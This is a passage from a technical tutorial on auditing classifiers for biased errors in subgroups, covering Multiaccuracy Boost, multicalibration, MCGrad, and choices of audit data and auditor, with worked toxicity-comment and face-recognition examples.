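Multiaccuracy limits bias, but people usually want to know about errors. A limit on bias easily gives a limit on errors when every comment in a group is non-toxic. Each wrongly flagged comment then has a score, and so a residual, above 0.5, and no comment has a negative residual to cancel it. If k of the group's comments are wrong, the violation is at least 0.5 × k/1,000. At α = 0.02, at most 40 of the group's 100 comments can be wrong. At α = 0.05, the limit rises to all 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out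 any number of errors.

Kim and colleagues prove a general version. Take a group with a share of at least γ. Define a target function that is +1 on the group's non-toxic members, −1 on its toxic members and 0 outside it. If some function in C differs from this target by at most τ on average, then the error rate of a multiaccurate classifier in the group is at most

2(α + τ)/γ.

For the quoted insults, γ = 0.1 and the rule h matches the target exactly, so τ = 0. The formula limits the error rate to at most 100% at α = 0.05 and 40% at α = 0.02, while the actual error rates in the worked audit were 60% and zero. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% requires a tolerance of α = 0.005, which takes five updates of the same kind.

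τ measures how closely the auditor's rules can match the correct answers in the group, and it can easily make the bound useless. Suppose 100 toxic comments use the same insults directly and the classifier scores each one 0.9. If the auditor can only test for insulting words, its closest rule covers all 200 comments. That rule differs from the target on the 100 direct insults, so τ = 0.1 and the bound is at least 200%.

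The audit would fail here. The rule's initial violation is 0.048, because the direct insults have slightly negative residuals. Lowering the odds of all 200 comments reduces the bias in scores for the quoted insults but increases it for the direct ones. When the scores of the 160 high-scoring comments fall to about 0.62, the two biases cancel and the auditor finds nothing at any tolerance, even though the classifier still flags the same 60 harmless comments.

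### How many rounds it takes

The procedure is sure to stop if the steps are small enough. The proof tracks the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the inputs. Kim and colleagues show that an update lowers this loss by at least

η × violation − η².

With η = α/4 and an error of at most α/4 in estimating the violation from a sample, each update lowers the loss by at least α²/16. The loss can't fall below zero, so the number of updates is at most 16/α² times the initial loss. For an initial loss of 0.3 and α = 0.02, that is at most 12,000 updates.

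The limit is loose, but small steps do take many rounds. At η = 0.005, the value the proof requires for α = 0.02, the worked audit would need about 580 updates instead of three. At a step size of 1, the formula does not guarantee any improvement, since 0.058 − 1 is negative. The audit's large steps still worked because they all moved the group's scores in the right direction.

They can also fail. In the case with direct insults, two updates at η = 1 lower the high scores too far, to 0.55, and the violation becomes −0.0115. With α = 0.01, the next update raises the scores back to 0.77, the following one lowers them again, and the run never ends. Someone who sees the violation change sign from round to round should reduce the step size.

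The theory also requires far more data than most audits have. Each round needs a number of fresh examples proportional to d/α², where d measures the size of the class C and is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of rules if C is finite. With 1,000 possible rules and α = 0.02, that is about 17,000 comments per round, ignoring constant factors. Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one batch when data are scarce and adding noise to limit overfitting. With only 1,000 comments, the theory doesn't guarantee that an audit's findings hold for new comments, so someone has to check them on separate data.

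### The do-no-harm bound

Lowering scores in one group could damage others that overlap with it. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on this for any group that has a share of at least γ and that the auditor can itself test for, in both directions. The group's error rate after the procedure is at most

3 × its original error rate + 4α/γ.

If the classifier made no errors on a group that contains a tenth of the data, the upper bound on the group's error rate after boosting is 80% at α = 0.02. Lowering the bound to 10% would require α = 0.0025. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in error in practice, though their own results include some increases.

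The condition on the auditor matters more than the constants. An auditor restricted to insulting words can't distinguish direct insults from quoted ones, so the bound doesn't protect direct insults as a group. In the example above, their scores fell from 0.9 to about 0.62, and with twice as many quoted insults in the data, they could have fallen below the threshold.

### Why later rounds find other groups

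A simple auditor can usually describe only one large pattern at a time, so it misses the others until the updates have reduced the one with the greatest violation.

Suppose that 30 of the classifier's other 40 errors are toxic comments written in a coded slang, each scored at 0.2. Their violation is 30 × 0.8/1,000 = 0.024. If the auditor can return only one rule per round, it picks quoted insults in the first three rounds, when their violation is 0.058, 0.048 and 0.034. The third update reduces it to 0.019, below that of the slang comments, so in round four the auditor returns h = −1 for the slang comments. The update raises their scores from 0.2 to 0.40 and reduces their violation to 0.018, so at α = 0.02 the audit stops. It has found the slang group but corrected none of its errors. At α = 0.05, the audit would have stopped after the first update, before finding the slang.

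A broad group can mask a narrower one inside it in the same way. If scores are slightly too low for a whole category and much too low for one part of it, a rule for the whole category may have a larger violation than a rule for that part alone, because it adds the bias from the rest of the category. Shifting the odds equally across the category then fixes most of the mild errors first. The remaining residuals are concentrated in the part with the severe errors, where a second auditor can find them.

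### The face study

Kim and colleagues tested the procedure on a neural network that labels faces as male or female. They modelled the experiment on Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru that found large differences in accuracy by sex and skin colour in three commercial systems. They trained the network on more than 200,000 photographs from the CelebA collection, and it correctly labelled 98.4% of held-out CelebA images.

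They then audited it on two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a has a similar mix of people to CelebA, with 21% women and 4.9% Black faces among its 6,880 test images. PPB, which comes from Gender Shades, has a much more even balance of sex and skin colour but is small, with 855 faces for the audit and 415 for testing. The auditor's input for each face was a short list of numbers from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. It was never given anyone's race or sex.

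For comparison, Kim and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the original network on the audit set, which requires full access to the model. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Test faces | Original network | After Multiaccuracy Boost | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| LFW+a, Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
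| PPB, women | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| PPB, men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| PPB, darker-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB, lighter-skinned women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The procedure took seven rounds on LFW+a and five on PPB. On both, it cut the error rate for women by at least half but raised it for men.

On LFW+a, extra errors among men offset most of the improvement among women. The test set has almost four times as many men as women, so the error rates imply about 170 fewer errors among women and about 135 more among men. The paper reports that the overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but weighting the separate rates for women and men by their shares of the test set gives 4.9%. The rates for Black and non-Black faces also give about 4.9%, so the reported 4.1% is probably a mistake. The rise among men is consistent with the do-no-harm bound, which allows three times the original rate,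 or 2.1%, even before adding the term for the tolerance.

The PPB results are clearer, although the numbers of people are small. The error rates for darker-skinned women correspond to 35 errors among 88 faces before Multiaccuracy Boost, 11 after it and 6 after retraining. The rates for men suggest an increase from one error to four. The fall from 35 to 11 is too large to dismiss as luck, but retraining left only five fewer errors than Multiaccuracy Boost among darker-skinned women.

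Retraining did better than Multiaccuracy Boost for most groups when the whole audit set was available. As Kim and colleagues reduced the size of the audit set, the gap narrowed, and Multiaccuracy Boost sometimes did better. It has an advantage with little data because a simple auditor has less to learn than two layers of a neural network, and because it keeps whatever the original classifier already does well. Customers who buy predictions from a company and can't retrain the model can still use Multiaccuracy Boost.

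### What the first two auditors picked out

For an audit, the functions h are more interesting than the corrected error rates. Kim and colleagues ranked the PPB test faces by the size of h. In the first round, the three highest-ranked faces were all women, both Black and white, and the lowest-ranked were men in suits. In the second round, after one update, the highest-ranked faces were all darker-skinned women. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first auditor mainly identified sex as the source of the bias, and that the second narrowed it to darker-skinned women.

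The conclusion agrees with the error rates, which were highest for women and especially for darker-skinned women. It also fits the way a broad group can hide a narrower one. But a handful of pictures is weak evidence for it. Women make up about 45% of PPB, so three faces picked at random would all be women about 9% of the time. PPB records everyone's sex and skin type, so the average size of h for each of the four combinations would have been a much better test than the top few images. Kim and colleagues also suggest that the network may treat suits as a strong sign of a man, but the evidence for this is even weaker. A low h only means that the auditor predicted little error on the men in suits. Showing that suits affect the network's answer would require changing the clothes while keeping the face the same.

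Kim and colleagues trained this auditor to predict the slope of the cross-entropy loss, 1/(1 − f − y), rather than plain residuals. In theory, this reduces the number of rounds needed. For a label of 0, the slope is 10 at a score of 0.9 and 100 at a score of 0.99, so confident errors count for much more than they do with residuals. To limit the effect of outliers, they used a gentler curve where the slope would exceed 10.

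The size of the slope also stays at 1 or more when the classifier is right. An example with a label of 0 and a score of 0.01 has a residual of only 0.01, but its slope is 1.01. For a label of 1, the slope is negative. An auditor that learned to tell women from men would therefore partly match the slopes even if the network made no mistakes. In the first round, it's hard to know how much of the ranking reflects the network's errors and how much reflects the label. Plain residuals avoid this ambiguity, so they are better for finding weak groups when speed is unimportant.

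### Income and disease prediction

Kim and colleagues used plain residuals in two further experiments, with small regression trees as auditors. They again withheld the attributes that define the groups and used them only to measure the results.

The first experiment predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The original neural network's training set had 27,145 people, the audit set had 3,017 and the test set had 15,060. After 50 rounds at a step size of 1, the overall error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. It fell from 24.2% to 18.3% for men and from 9.3% to 7.2% for women. For Black women, who already had the lowest rate, it fell from 4.8% to 4.5%.

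The second used 60 health measurements from each of 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but the diseases were invented. Kim and colleagues gave each of four groups, defined by age and sex, a different formula linking the measurements to the disease. The original network's error rate was 36.8% for older women, the smallest group, and 18.9% overall. The procedure reduced these rates to 26.5% and 16.0%. Older women also had the simplest formula, a linear one. The network probably failed on them because they were few and followed a different rule from everyone else, and a simple auditor can detect that sort of failure.

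In both experiments, the procedure beat separate networks trained for each group on the audit data. Those networks were easy to beat. The one for Black women, who made up 4.8% of the income data, had only about 145 people to learn from. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from poor training of the original models. If better training would have reduced errors for every group, some of what the auditors found was general underfitting rather than a weakness in particular groups. The income results suggest this happened, since the error rate fell for every group they report and fell most in the largest groups.

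### Auditing as a learning problem

Multiaccuracy Boost descends from an algorithm that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan published in 2009 for a problem about randomness in complexity theory. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues adapted it to predictions about people. Their version starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, then goes through a list of groups. When a group's average prediction is too far from its true average, the algorithm adds the difference to every member's prediction and clips the results to between 0 and 1. They measure the bias within each group without weighting it by the group's share of the population, and consider only groups whose share is at least γ. The number of corrections is at most on the order of 1/(α²γ).

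Checking every group on a list works for a few hundred groups. But 20 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million groups if each group is defined by requiring all the attributes in some subset to be present. Kearns and colleagues note that the number of examples needed to estimate a rate for every group grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computing time rather than data. Training an auditor replaces the search through the list with a learning problem, and they showed that the two are essentially the same task.

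They studied groups in which a classifier's rate of positive answers, or of false positives, differs from its overall rate. Checking single attributes can miss such groups. In their example, a classifier says yes to all Black men and white women and no to all Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, men and women each get a yes half the time, and so do Black and white people. The problem also occurs in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fair often equalise results across single attributes but leave large differences between combinations of them.

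A numerical example shows the equivalence. Suppose a very poor classifier flags 500 of 1,000 non-toxic comments, including 160 of the 200 that contain a quotation. The group with quotations makes up 0.2 of the comments, and its false positive rate is 0.8, which is 0.3 above the average. Kearns and colleagues would multiply 0.2 by 0.3 to get a violation of 0.06. A rule that predicts "flagged" for comments with a quotation and "not flagged" for the rest matches the classifier on 160 comments with quotations and 460 without, or 62% of them. Its advantage over a coin toss is 0.12, twice the violation. The same arithmetic works in reverse, so a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance also identifies a group with an unusual false positive rate.

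Kearns and colleagues proved that an efficient auditor for a class of groups can be turned into an efficient weak agnostic learner for that class, and vice versa. Whenever some rule in the class beats chance by a given margin, a weak agnostic learner finds a rule that beats chance by some smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the data perfectly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for multicalibration.

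Auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which is believed to be intractable in the worst case even for simple classes, such as groups defined by a combination of attributes or by a weighted sum of them. Under standard complexity assumptions, there are data sets on which no fast method can reliably audit for such groups. But the equivalence holds for each data set separately, so if boosting, logistic regression or another ordinary method can learn the relevant rule on a data set, it can also audit that data set. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit a data set about crime in US communities, searching groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes.

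"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" uses an auditor during training, whereas Kim and colleagues' Multiaccuracy Boost audits a finished classifier. Training is a game in which the auditor repeatedly finds the group with the largest violation and a learner adjusts the classifier to reduce it. The aim is equal rates across groups, which can lower accuracy. Multiaccuracy Boost corrects scores towards the true labels, so removing bias usually improves accuracy.

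The choice also affects what counts as a finding. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a perfect forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%. A test for equal treatment of sunny days reports a problem, because the forecast chance of rain on those days is much higher in the first city. A test for bias doesn't, because it rains on 80% of days in the first city and 20% in the second. An audit for classifier errors should use the test for bias, or it will report groups that merely have a different share of toxic comments.

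Auditing is a learning problem, so a clean result depends on the learner. When Multiaccuracy Boost stops in the first round, the scores may be unbiased on every group in the class, or the learner may have missed a group on which they are biased. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor can't identify mistakes that are too complicated for it. A positive result can also be hard to interpret. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a weak agnostic learner may return a function from outside the class of groups it was searching. That function can still correct the scores, but it may not correspond to any group a person could name.

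## Choosing the audit data, the representation and the auditor

When an audit finds nothing, the auditor may have been unable to detect the failing group. The groups it can detect depend on choices made before the first round: which labelled examples to use, what to predict for each one, which learning method to train, and which representation (the list of numbers or attributes that describes each input) to give it.

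### Who should be in the audit set

The audit set should come from the inputs the classifier handles in use, because no auditor can find a group that is missing from its data. Kim and colleagues also allow a set that deliberately includes more people from groups that have faced discrimination. Extra members make a group easier to find. If quoted insults made up 30% of the audit set instead of 10%, their violation would be 0.174 instead of 0.058, even though the classifier would be no worse. Auditing can still help a small group. Multiaccuracy Boost more than halved the error rate for Black women, who made up only 2.1% of LFW+a.

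Anyone who enriches an audit set this way has to select examples by their inputs, not their labels, or the audit will report a bias that the selection created. Suppose half of the comments scored at 0.5 are toxic, so the score is right on average. If the audit set includes all of the toxic comments but only half of the others, two thirds of those that remain are toxic, and the average residual of those that remain is −0.17.

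Training data are misleading for an audit partly because a model usually has a low error rate on them, and partly because fitting the model can make a group's errors cancel out. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, note that when least squares fits a linear model, the training residuals have no correlation with any feature in the model. If one of those features marks quoted insults, the residuals of that group's training examples add up to exactly zero. An audit on the training set would then pass the group automatically, even if the model does badly on new members of the group.

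Ye and Li prove that an audit partly carries over to a population with a different mix of inputs if the auditor's functions can express how much more or less common each kind of input becomes. Suppose the scores pass an audit at a tolerance of 0.02, both for quoted insults and for all other comments. The classifier then moves to a site where quoted insults make up half the comments instead of a tenth. Their weight is multiplied by 5 and that of the other comments by about 0.56, so the average bias on the new site is at most 5.56 × 0.02, or about 0.11. This assumes that the same kinds of comment still deserve the same labels, so the old audit gives no guarantee if moderators change their policy.

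### How many examples a group needs

The average residual in a group is uncertain by about s/√k, where k is the number of members in the audit set and s is the standard deviation of their residuals. In the quoted-insult group, s is about 0.4. If an auditor searches 1,000 rules, some will look biased by chance. To keep the risk of any such false alarm near 5%, the auditor should flag a group only when its bias is at least about four times the uncertainty. Detecting a bias in the quoted-insult group therefore takes about (4 × 0.4/bias)² members.

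| Average residual in the group | Members needed | Audit set if the group is 10% of inputs | Audit set if the group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.30 | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 0.10 | 256 | 2,560 | 25,600 |

These figures are minimums, because they give only about even odds of passing the test and assume that the auditor proposes exactly the right group. Even so, 1,000 comments are plenty to detect a severe failure in a tenth of the data and far too few to detect a mild failure in a hundredth of it.

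Kim and colleagues' theory is more demanding, requiring a number of examples proportional to 1/α². Since α applies to the group's share times its bias, that number grows with the square of 1/share. Ye and Li divide the violation by the root mean square of the auditor's function, which for a group is the square root of its share, so the number of examples grows only in proportion to 1/share, as in the table. This division also makes small groups more visible. For the earlier groups of 100 and 30 comments with the same bias, the violations rise from 0.058 and 0.017 to 0.18 and 0.10.

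Their bound also covers an audit that reuses one set of examples, because the number of rounds enters the bound only through its logarithm. A run of 580 rounds adds about 6 to the measure of the auditor's complexity, whereas using fresh data in every round would multiply the number of examples required by 580. The bound assumes no function in the run is confined to a vanishingly small share of the data.

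Related examples provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits the confidence scores of language models, using several answers to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt often share a mistake, and a test that treats them as independent can wrongly flag well-calibrated scores as miscalibrated. The paper therefore averages the residuals within each prompt and compares only different prompts. For comments, the equivalent is to keep each thread or author entirely in one part of the data, since ten replies that quote the same insult are closer to one example than to ten.

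### What the auditor should predict

The simplest target is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. Its average is the error rate, which is easy to understand, and errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. But, like AdaBoost's weight update, it doesn't reflect how far off each score was. It also flags inputs whose labels nobody could predict. If half the comments of some ambiguous kind are toxic and nothing in the text shows which, even the best classifier gets half of them wrong.

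The signed residual is unaffected by this kind of uncertainty because it averages to zero wherever the scores match the true frequencies. It also shows the direction of a bias, but opposite errors within a group cancel. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.6 to 125 comments that repeat someone else's insult.

| Comments | Number | Score | Label | Residual of each | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
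| Repeat the insult to report it | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +30 |
| Repeat the insult to endorse it | 75 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | −30 |

A rule that picks out all 125 comments has a violation of zero, although the classifier wrongly flags 50 of them. Dividing the comments by score, as Multiaccuracy Boost does, doesn't help here because they all have the same score. An auditor trained on wrong and right answers would find an error rate of 40%, but a score of 0.6 already implies that rate, so this wouldn't show that a better classifier is possible. The auditor needs an attribute that separates reporting from endorsing, which would let the signed residual reveal both biases.

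Kim and colleagues trained their face auditor on the slope of the cross-entropy loss, which emphasises confident errors. They show that the number of rounds then grows with log(1/α) instead of 1/α². Ye and Li obtain similarly fast convergence from plain residuals under squared error, if the step size adapts in each round and the auditor always finds a fixed fraction of the largest remaining bias. The slope stays large even where the classifier is right, and speed is therefore a weak reason to accept that drawback.

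The last option is to examine the residual separately at each level of the score, which is the idea behind multicalibration. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) defines multicalibration as a bound on the average residual for every group and every interval of scores. This average is taken over all the data, with the residual counted as zero for examples outside the group or the interval, and its absolute value must be at most α times a scale factor for the group. The factor is the square root of the average of f(1 − f) over all the data, counted as zero outside the group, so it reflects how much the average residual would vary by chance.

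The multicalibration measure sorts a group's examples by score, finds the consecutive run whose residuals have the largest total in either direction, and divides that total by the size of the group. The residuals of the 100 quoted insults are all positive and total 58, so the result is 0.58. The chance variation is √(100 × 0.09)/100 = 0.03, because f(1 − f) is 0.09 at scores of both 0.9 and 0.1. The result is therefore about 19 times the chance variation, whereas a calibrated classifier would average about 1.6 times in a large group. The multicalibration error is the largest such ratio over all groups, so some of it is due to chance when there are thousands of groups.

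Sorting avoids the fixed bins used in the usual calibration error, whose value depends on where the bins begin and end. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) found that a fixed-bin measure can rank the worse of two models higher when corrections differ between regions of the data. They prefer to compare models by cross-entropy loss or squared error.

Dividing the data finely by score also creates small cells. In Ye and Li's simulations, using one, two or four score ranges made little difference to the bias in groups, while many small cells slightly increased the overall prediction error. The auditor and its access to group information mattered much more. Multicalibration is worth the extra data mainly when people act on the scores themselves, or when opposite errors probably occur at different scores.

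### Independent features or the model's own layers

Images and text need a representation that turns each input into a manageable list of numbers. Kim and colleagues compared three for their face classifier: one from the autoencoder (an image-compressing network) in their main experiment, and the outputs of the classifier's last and second-to-last layers. The table gives error rates in per cent after Multiaccuracy Boost.

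| Auditor's input | PPB, darker-skinned women | PPB, all | LFW+a, women | LFW+a, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12.5 | 3.9 | 11.3 | 3.2 |
| Classifier's last layer | 13.6 | 4.3 | 13.6 | 2.6 |
| Classifier's second-to-last layer | 17.0 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder works best but that the other two are competitive. The evidence for this ranking is weak. With about 88 darker-skinned women in the PPB test set, the three rates correspond to 11, 12 and 15 errors. On LFW+a, the autoencoder did better for women and worse for men. Weighting the LFW+a rates by the shares of women and men gives overall error rates of 4.9%, 4.9% and 4.5%, so the second-to-last layer gave the fewest errors.

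A model's own layers may still lack the feature that defines a weak group. Training rewards a classifier for keeping what helps it predict the label on its training data, and it can discard everything else. Suppose the toxicity classifier's last layer records how insulting the words are but not whether they are inside quotation marks. A quoted insult and a direct one then produce the same list of numbers, so any auditor that receives this list must predict the same residual for both. The missing feature may also be the reason for the errors. An autoencoder has to keep enough to rebuild the input, including details such as skin colour in a photograph, whether or not they help predict the label.

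This explanation can't account for every result in the table. If the last layer is computed from the one before it, it can't contain information the earlier layer lacks, yet the earlier layer did worse on PPB. With only 855 faces in the audit set, a simple auditor may have failed to extract information that was there. Autoencoders can also lose details that the auditor needs. For example, an autoencoder can drop a pair of quotation marks from a comment and barely affect the quality of the reconstruction, because the marks are such a small part of the text.

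Lavi and colleagues deliberately use the model's own representation. They cluster inputs by the network's internal activations, or by how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and then correct the scores in each cluster. The correction matched or beat strong global methods on cross-entropy loss and squared error across six tabular data sets and several image and text benchmarks. They say that their method targets differences the model has already encoded. It therefore suits groups that the model processes differently from others, such as all comments in which one slur affects its prediction. An independent representation is better for properties that the model may not encode, and an auditor who has the resources should try both.

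The errors an audit can detect depend on the features it receives. In an example from Dey and colleagues, a language model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of the answers are correct, but the wrong answers are exactly those that require converting between minutes and hours. An audit that receives only the confidence score finds perfect calibration, while one that also receives the type of question finds an average residual of +0.8 on conversions. The average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and adjusting the score alone cannot reduce it because every answer has the same score.

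They also compared a score-only test with one that also used features, on artificial data with two score levels and two equally common subgroups. When the subgroups' errors cancelled at each score, only the test with features detected them. When the distortion depended only on the score, the score-only test did better, so extra features make the test worse if the problem is simple.

Internal activations sometimes add useful information. Dey and colleagues trained predictors of whether four language models would answer correctly on two sets of questions. Using activations clearly improved on using only the probabilities of the answer options in two of the eight comparisons, and the other six were inconclusive.

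Any auditor can fail if the audit leaves out the variables that define a group. Ye and Li simulated a numerical outcome that depends on five continuous variables and two yes-or-no variables, which stand for gender and ethnicity. The yes-or-no variables shift the outcome by 0, −0.7, +0.8 and +0.5 in the four groups they define. If the groups are the same size, a model without these variables can do no better than add the average shift of 0.15 for everyone. Its predictions are then 0.85 too high in one group and 0.65 too low in another, but unbiased overall. When Ye and Li left both variables out of the audit, none of the auditors, including flexible trees, noticeably reduced the groups' bias.

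This is consistent with the face study, where the auditor worked without labels for race and sex, because photographs contain many features that correlate with both. In the simulation, the five remaining variables apparently carried no information about the groups. The auditor needs usable information about a group but not necessarily a label for it, so an audit of comments can work without a "quotation" label if it receives punctuation or a good text embedding (a list of numbers computed from the text).

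### Which shapes each auditor can find

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It predicts the residual as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so it finds biases that grow steadily in one direction, such as scores that rise too much with each additional swear word. It fits only one coefficient per number and works with small audit sets and embeddings. Kim and colleagues used it this way on faces. It is poor at isolating combinations of attributes.

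Suppose that quoted insults, direct insults, harmless quotations and comments with neither an insult nor a quotation are equally common, and that quoted insults have a bias of 0.58 while the other three groups have none. A linear auditor without the penalty predicts 0.435 for quoted insults, 0.145 for direct insults and for harmless quotations, and −0.145 for comments with neither. A tree with two levels of yes-or-no questions predicts the correct bias for all four groups, 0.58 for quoted insults and zero for the rest.

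Shallow trees suit tables of meaningful attributes, because each region is defined by a short list of conditions that a person can read. A tree with five levels, the limit Kim and colleagues used for income, can have 32 regions. With 1,000 comments, each region would hold about 31 on average, so some regions will look biased by chance. Trees are less suited to embeddings, where a property usually corresponds to a mixture of many numbers. A tree that splits on one number at a time needs many splits to approximate a boundary that depends on such a mixture.

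Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees and can follow curved or irregular boundaries. They need more data, and the group they find may have no short description.

Ye and Li's theory explains why more rounds help some auditors and not others. They show that boosting can eventually remove bias on every function that is a sum of the auditor's functions, or a limit of such sums. A sum of linear functions is also linear, so with a fixed representation a linear auditor can't find new shapes in later rounds, but a tree auditor can. On one variable, k single-question trees divide the line into up to k + 1 intervals. More generally, T trees of depth d can together divide the inputs into up to (2^d)^T cells. Finding an interaction still requires combining questions within a tree, because any sum of single-question trees is a sum of separate effects for each attribute. Such a sum has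 the same trouble with quoted insults as the linear auditor.

The theory also limits the bias that remains when the procedure stops. For a group whose indicator belongs to this larger class, the average residual is at most 2α/(κ√γ), where γ is the group's share and κ is the fraction of the largest available bias that the auditor finds. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.13 for a perfect auditor (κ = 1) and 0.25 for one that finds only half of the largest bias (κ = 0.5). Nobody can observe κ directly, so the true limit is unknown in practice.

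In their simulation, Ye and Li audited a linear model and a random forest (an average of many trees) with constant, linear and tree auditors. A constant auditor adds one number to all predictions in a region. When they did not divide the data into the four groups, the constant auditor achieved little and tended to increase the prediction error after a few rounds, while linear and tree auditors reduced both bias and error much more. Dividing the data by group let even the constant auditor correct much of the bias, but tree auditors still reduced the prediction error more.

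Ye and Li then measured bias in unlisted groups with curved boundaries. Constant and linear auditors reduced this bias only slightly, and trees reduced it much more. They recommend building known groups into the audit and using trees when little is known in advance. This advice is based on simulations with seven variables and a numerical outcome. It suits tabular data better than embeddings, where a linear auditor can still be the better choice if the audit set is small.

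### When to stop

An expressive auditor eventually starts to fit noise in the audit set. As in ordinary boosting, the loss on held-out examples shows when this happens. Once the corrected model's loss on these examples rises, new rules probably describe noise and shouldn't be reported as groups.

Ye and Li found that the best stopping point depends mainly on the sum of the step sizes and hardly at all on the size of each step. If the best total is 3, for example, the run should stop after about 30 rounds at a step size of 0.1 or 300 rounds at 0.01. With more data, the best stopping point came later and the exact choice mattered less. Of the stopping rules they compared, threefold cross-validation, which holds out each third of the data in turn, worked well in all the settings. Rules that stop after a number of rounds without improvement did slightly worse, because they reserve more data for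 monitoring.

### MCGrad and large data without listed groups

Many multicalibration methods require a list of groups, and Tax and colleagues report that engineers at Meta often struggle to write one. Their tool, MCGrad, needs only a set of features and uses gradient-boosted trees to search for the groups.

1. Split the labelled examples into a training part and a validation part, and convert each score to log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)).
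2. Add the current score to each example's features.
3. Train boosted trees on the training part to predict a correction to the log-odds.
4. Add the correction, and multiply the result by the constant that minimises the cross-entropy loss. The constant is usually close to 1 and makes up for the trees' small step size.
5. Measure the loss on the validation part. If it has fallen, return to step 2 with the new scores. If not, discard the round.
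6. Repeat the successful number of rounds on all the examples.

Step 2 makes this multicalibration. A tree can first split on whether a comment contains a quotation and then on whether its score exceeds 0.8. This separates the 60 false alarms, with a residual of 0.9, from the 40 correct answers. Correcting the scores moves comments into different score intervals, where new biases can appear, so one round may not be enough. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of 11 public data sets. Step 5 is a form of early stopping. If even the first round raises the validation loss, MCGrad returns the original scores.

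Its default settings assume plenty of data. Each final region of a tree must contain at least 160 examples, so the 100 quoted insults could never have a region to themselves. The sum of f(1 − f) over a region's examples must also reach 20. At a score of 0.9, each comment contributes 0.09, so a region needs at least 223 comments. At 0.99, it needs more than 2,000. This second rule prevents overfitting near 0 and 1, but it also makes small groups of very confident errors hard to isolate. An auditor looking for such errors would have to lower that minimum and rely more on fresh data to reject false findings.

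The 11 public data sets had between 11,000 and 3.2 million examples. MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, measured over a large collection of automatically generated groups. A tree method that requires listed groups reduced it by 12%, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced it by 1.4%. The reductions were much closer on the listed groups themselves: 54% for MCGrad, which didn't use the list, and 51% and 36% for the other two methods, which did. The original model was always a logistic regression, which can't represent interactions between features unless someone adds them. Some of the gain therefore comes from adding trees to a simple model, and a stronger model would leave less to correct.

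Meta's production results partly answer this concern. On one platform, 27 models were already boosted trees whose scores had a standard global correction. Replacing that correction with MCGrad gave significantly better results in live tests for 24 of them. On another platform, MCGrad reduced the cross-entropy loss for 88.7% of 120 models. For the worst tenth, however, the calibration error rose by at least 7.6%, and in a later test of 65 models it rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of these cases and traced most to mistakes in the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations.

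These results show that boosted trees can find correctable errors at scale without a list of groups. They are weaker evidence about audits, because the production tests measured prediction quality and overall calibration, not bias within groups. MCGrad also returns corrected scores instead of a description of where the old ones were wrong, so an auditor would have to extract the groups from hundreds of trees. Tax and colleagues haven't tested MCGrad on text or images.

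### Choices and their failure signs

| Choice | When it fits | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Audit set sampled from live inputs | Default | The leading rules rest on a few examples, or on many from one thread or author |
| Audit set enriched with rare inputs | Suspected small groups | Residuals lean the same way in every group, which suggests selection by label |
| Wrong or right as target | Errors in both directions matter | Annotators disagree about the labels of the reported examples |
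| Signed residual | Default | A group has a high error rate but almost no violation |
| Slope of the loss | Confident errors matter most | The auditor's ranking follows the label, or a few extreme scores dominate |
| Residual at each score level | Large data; people act on the scores | Findings change when the score ranges move slightly |
| Model's own layers | Groups that the model treats distinctively | An independent representation reveals a group that the layers miss |
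| Independent representation | Properties that the model may ignore | Rules follow irrelevant properties, such as length or background |
| Ridge regression | Embeddings; small audit sets | Reported groups mix biased and unbiased examples |
| Shallow trees | Tables of readable attributes | The first split changes when the data are resampled |
| Boosted trees | Large data; unknown or irregular groups | Loss falls on the audit set but rises on held-out examples |

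## Checking that a weak group is real

If you search enough candidate groups, you will always find one with a high error rate. The high rate may reflect a real weakness of the classifier, but it may also come from chance in the audit set, wrong labels, or comments that nobody could classify reliably, and each explanation needs its own check.

### Groups that look bad by chance

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% on every kind of comment, so it has no weak groups. An auditor examines 1,000 candidate groups of 50 comments each. Each group contains five errors on average, but under the binomial distribution it has a 2.45% chance of containing ten or more. About 25 of the 1,000 groups will therefore have an observed error rate of 20% or higher, and on average one will reach 26%. These groups will come first if the auditor sorts the candidates by error rate.

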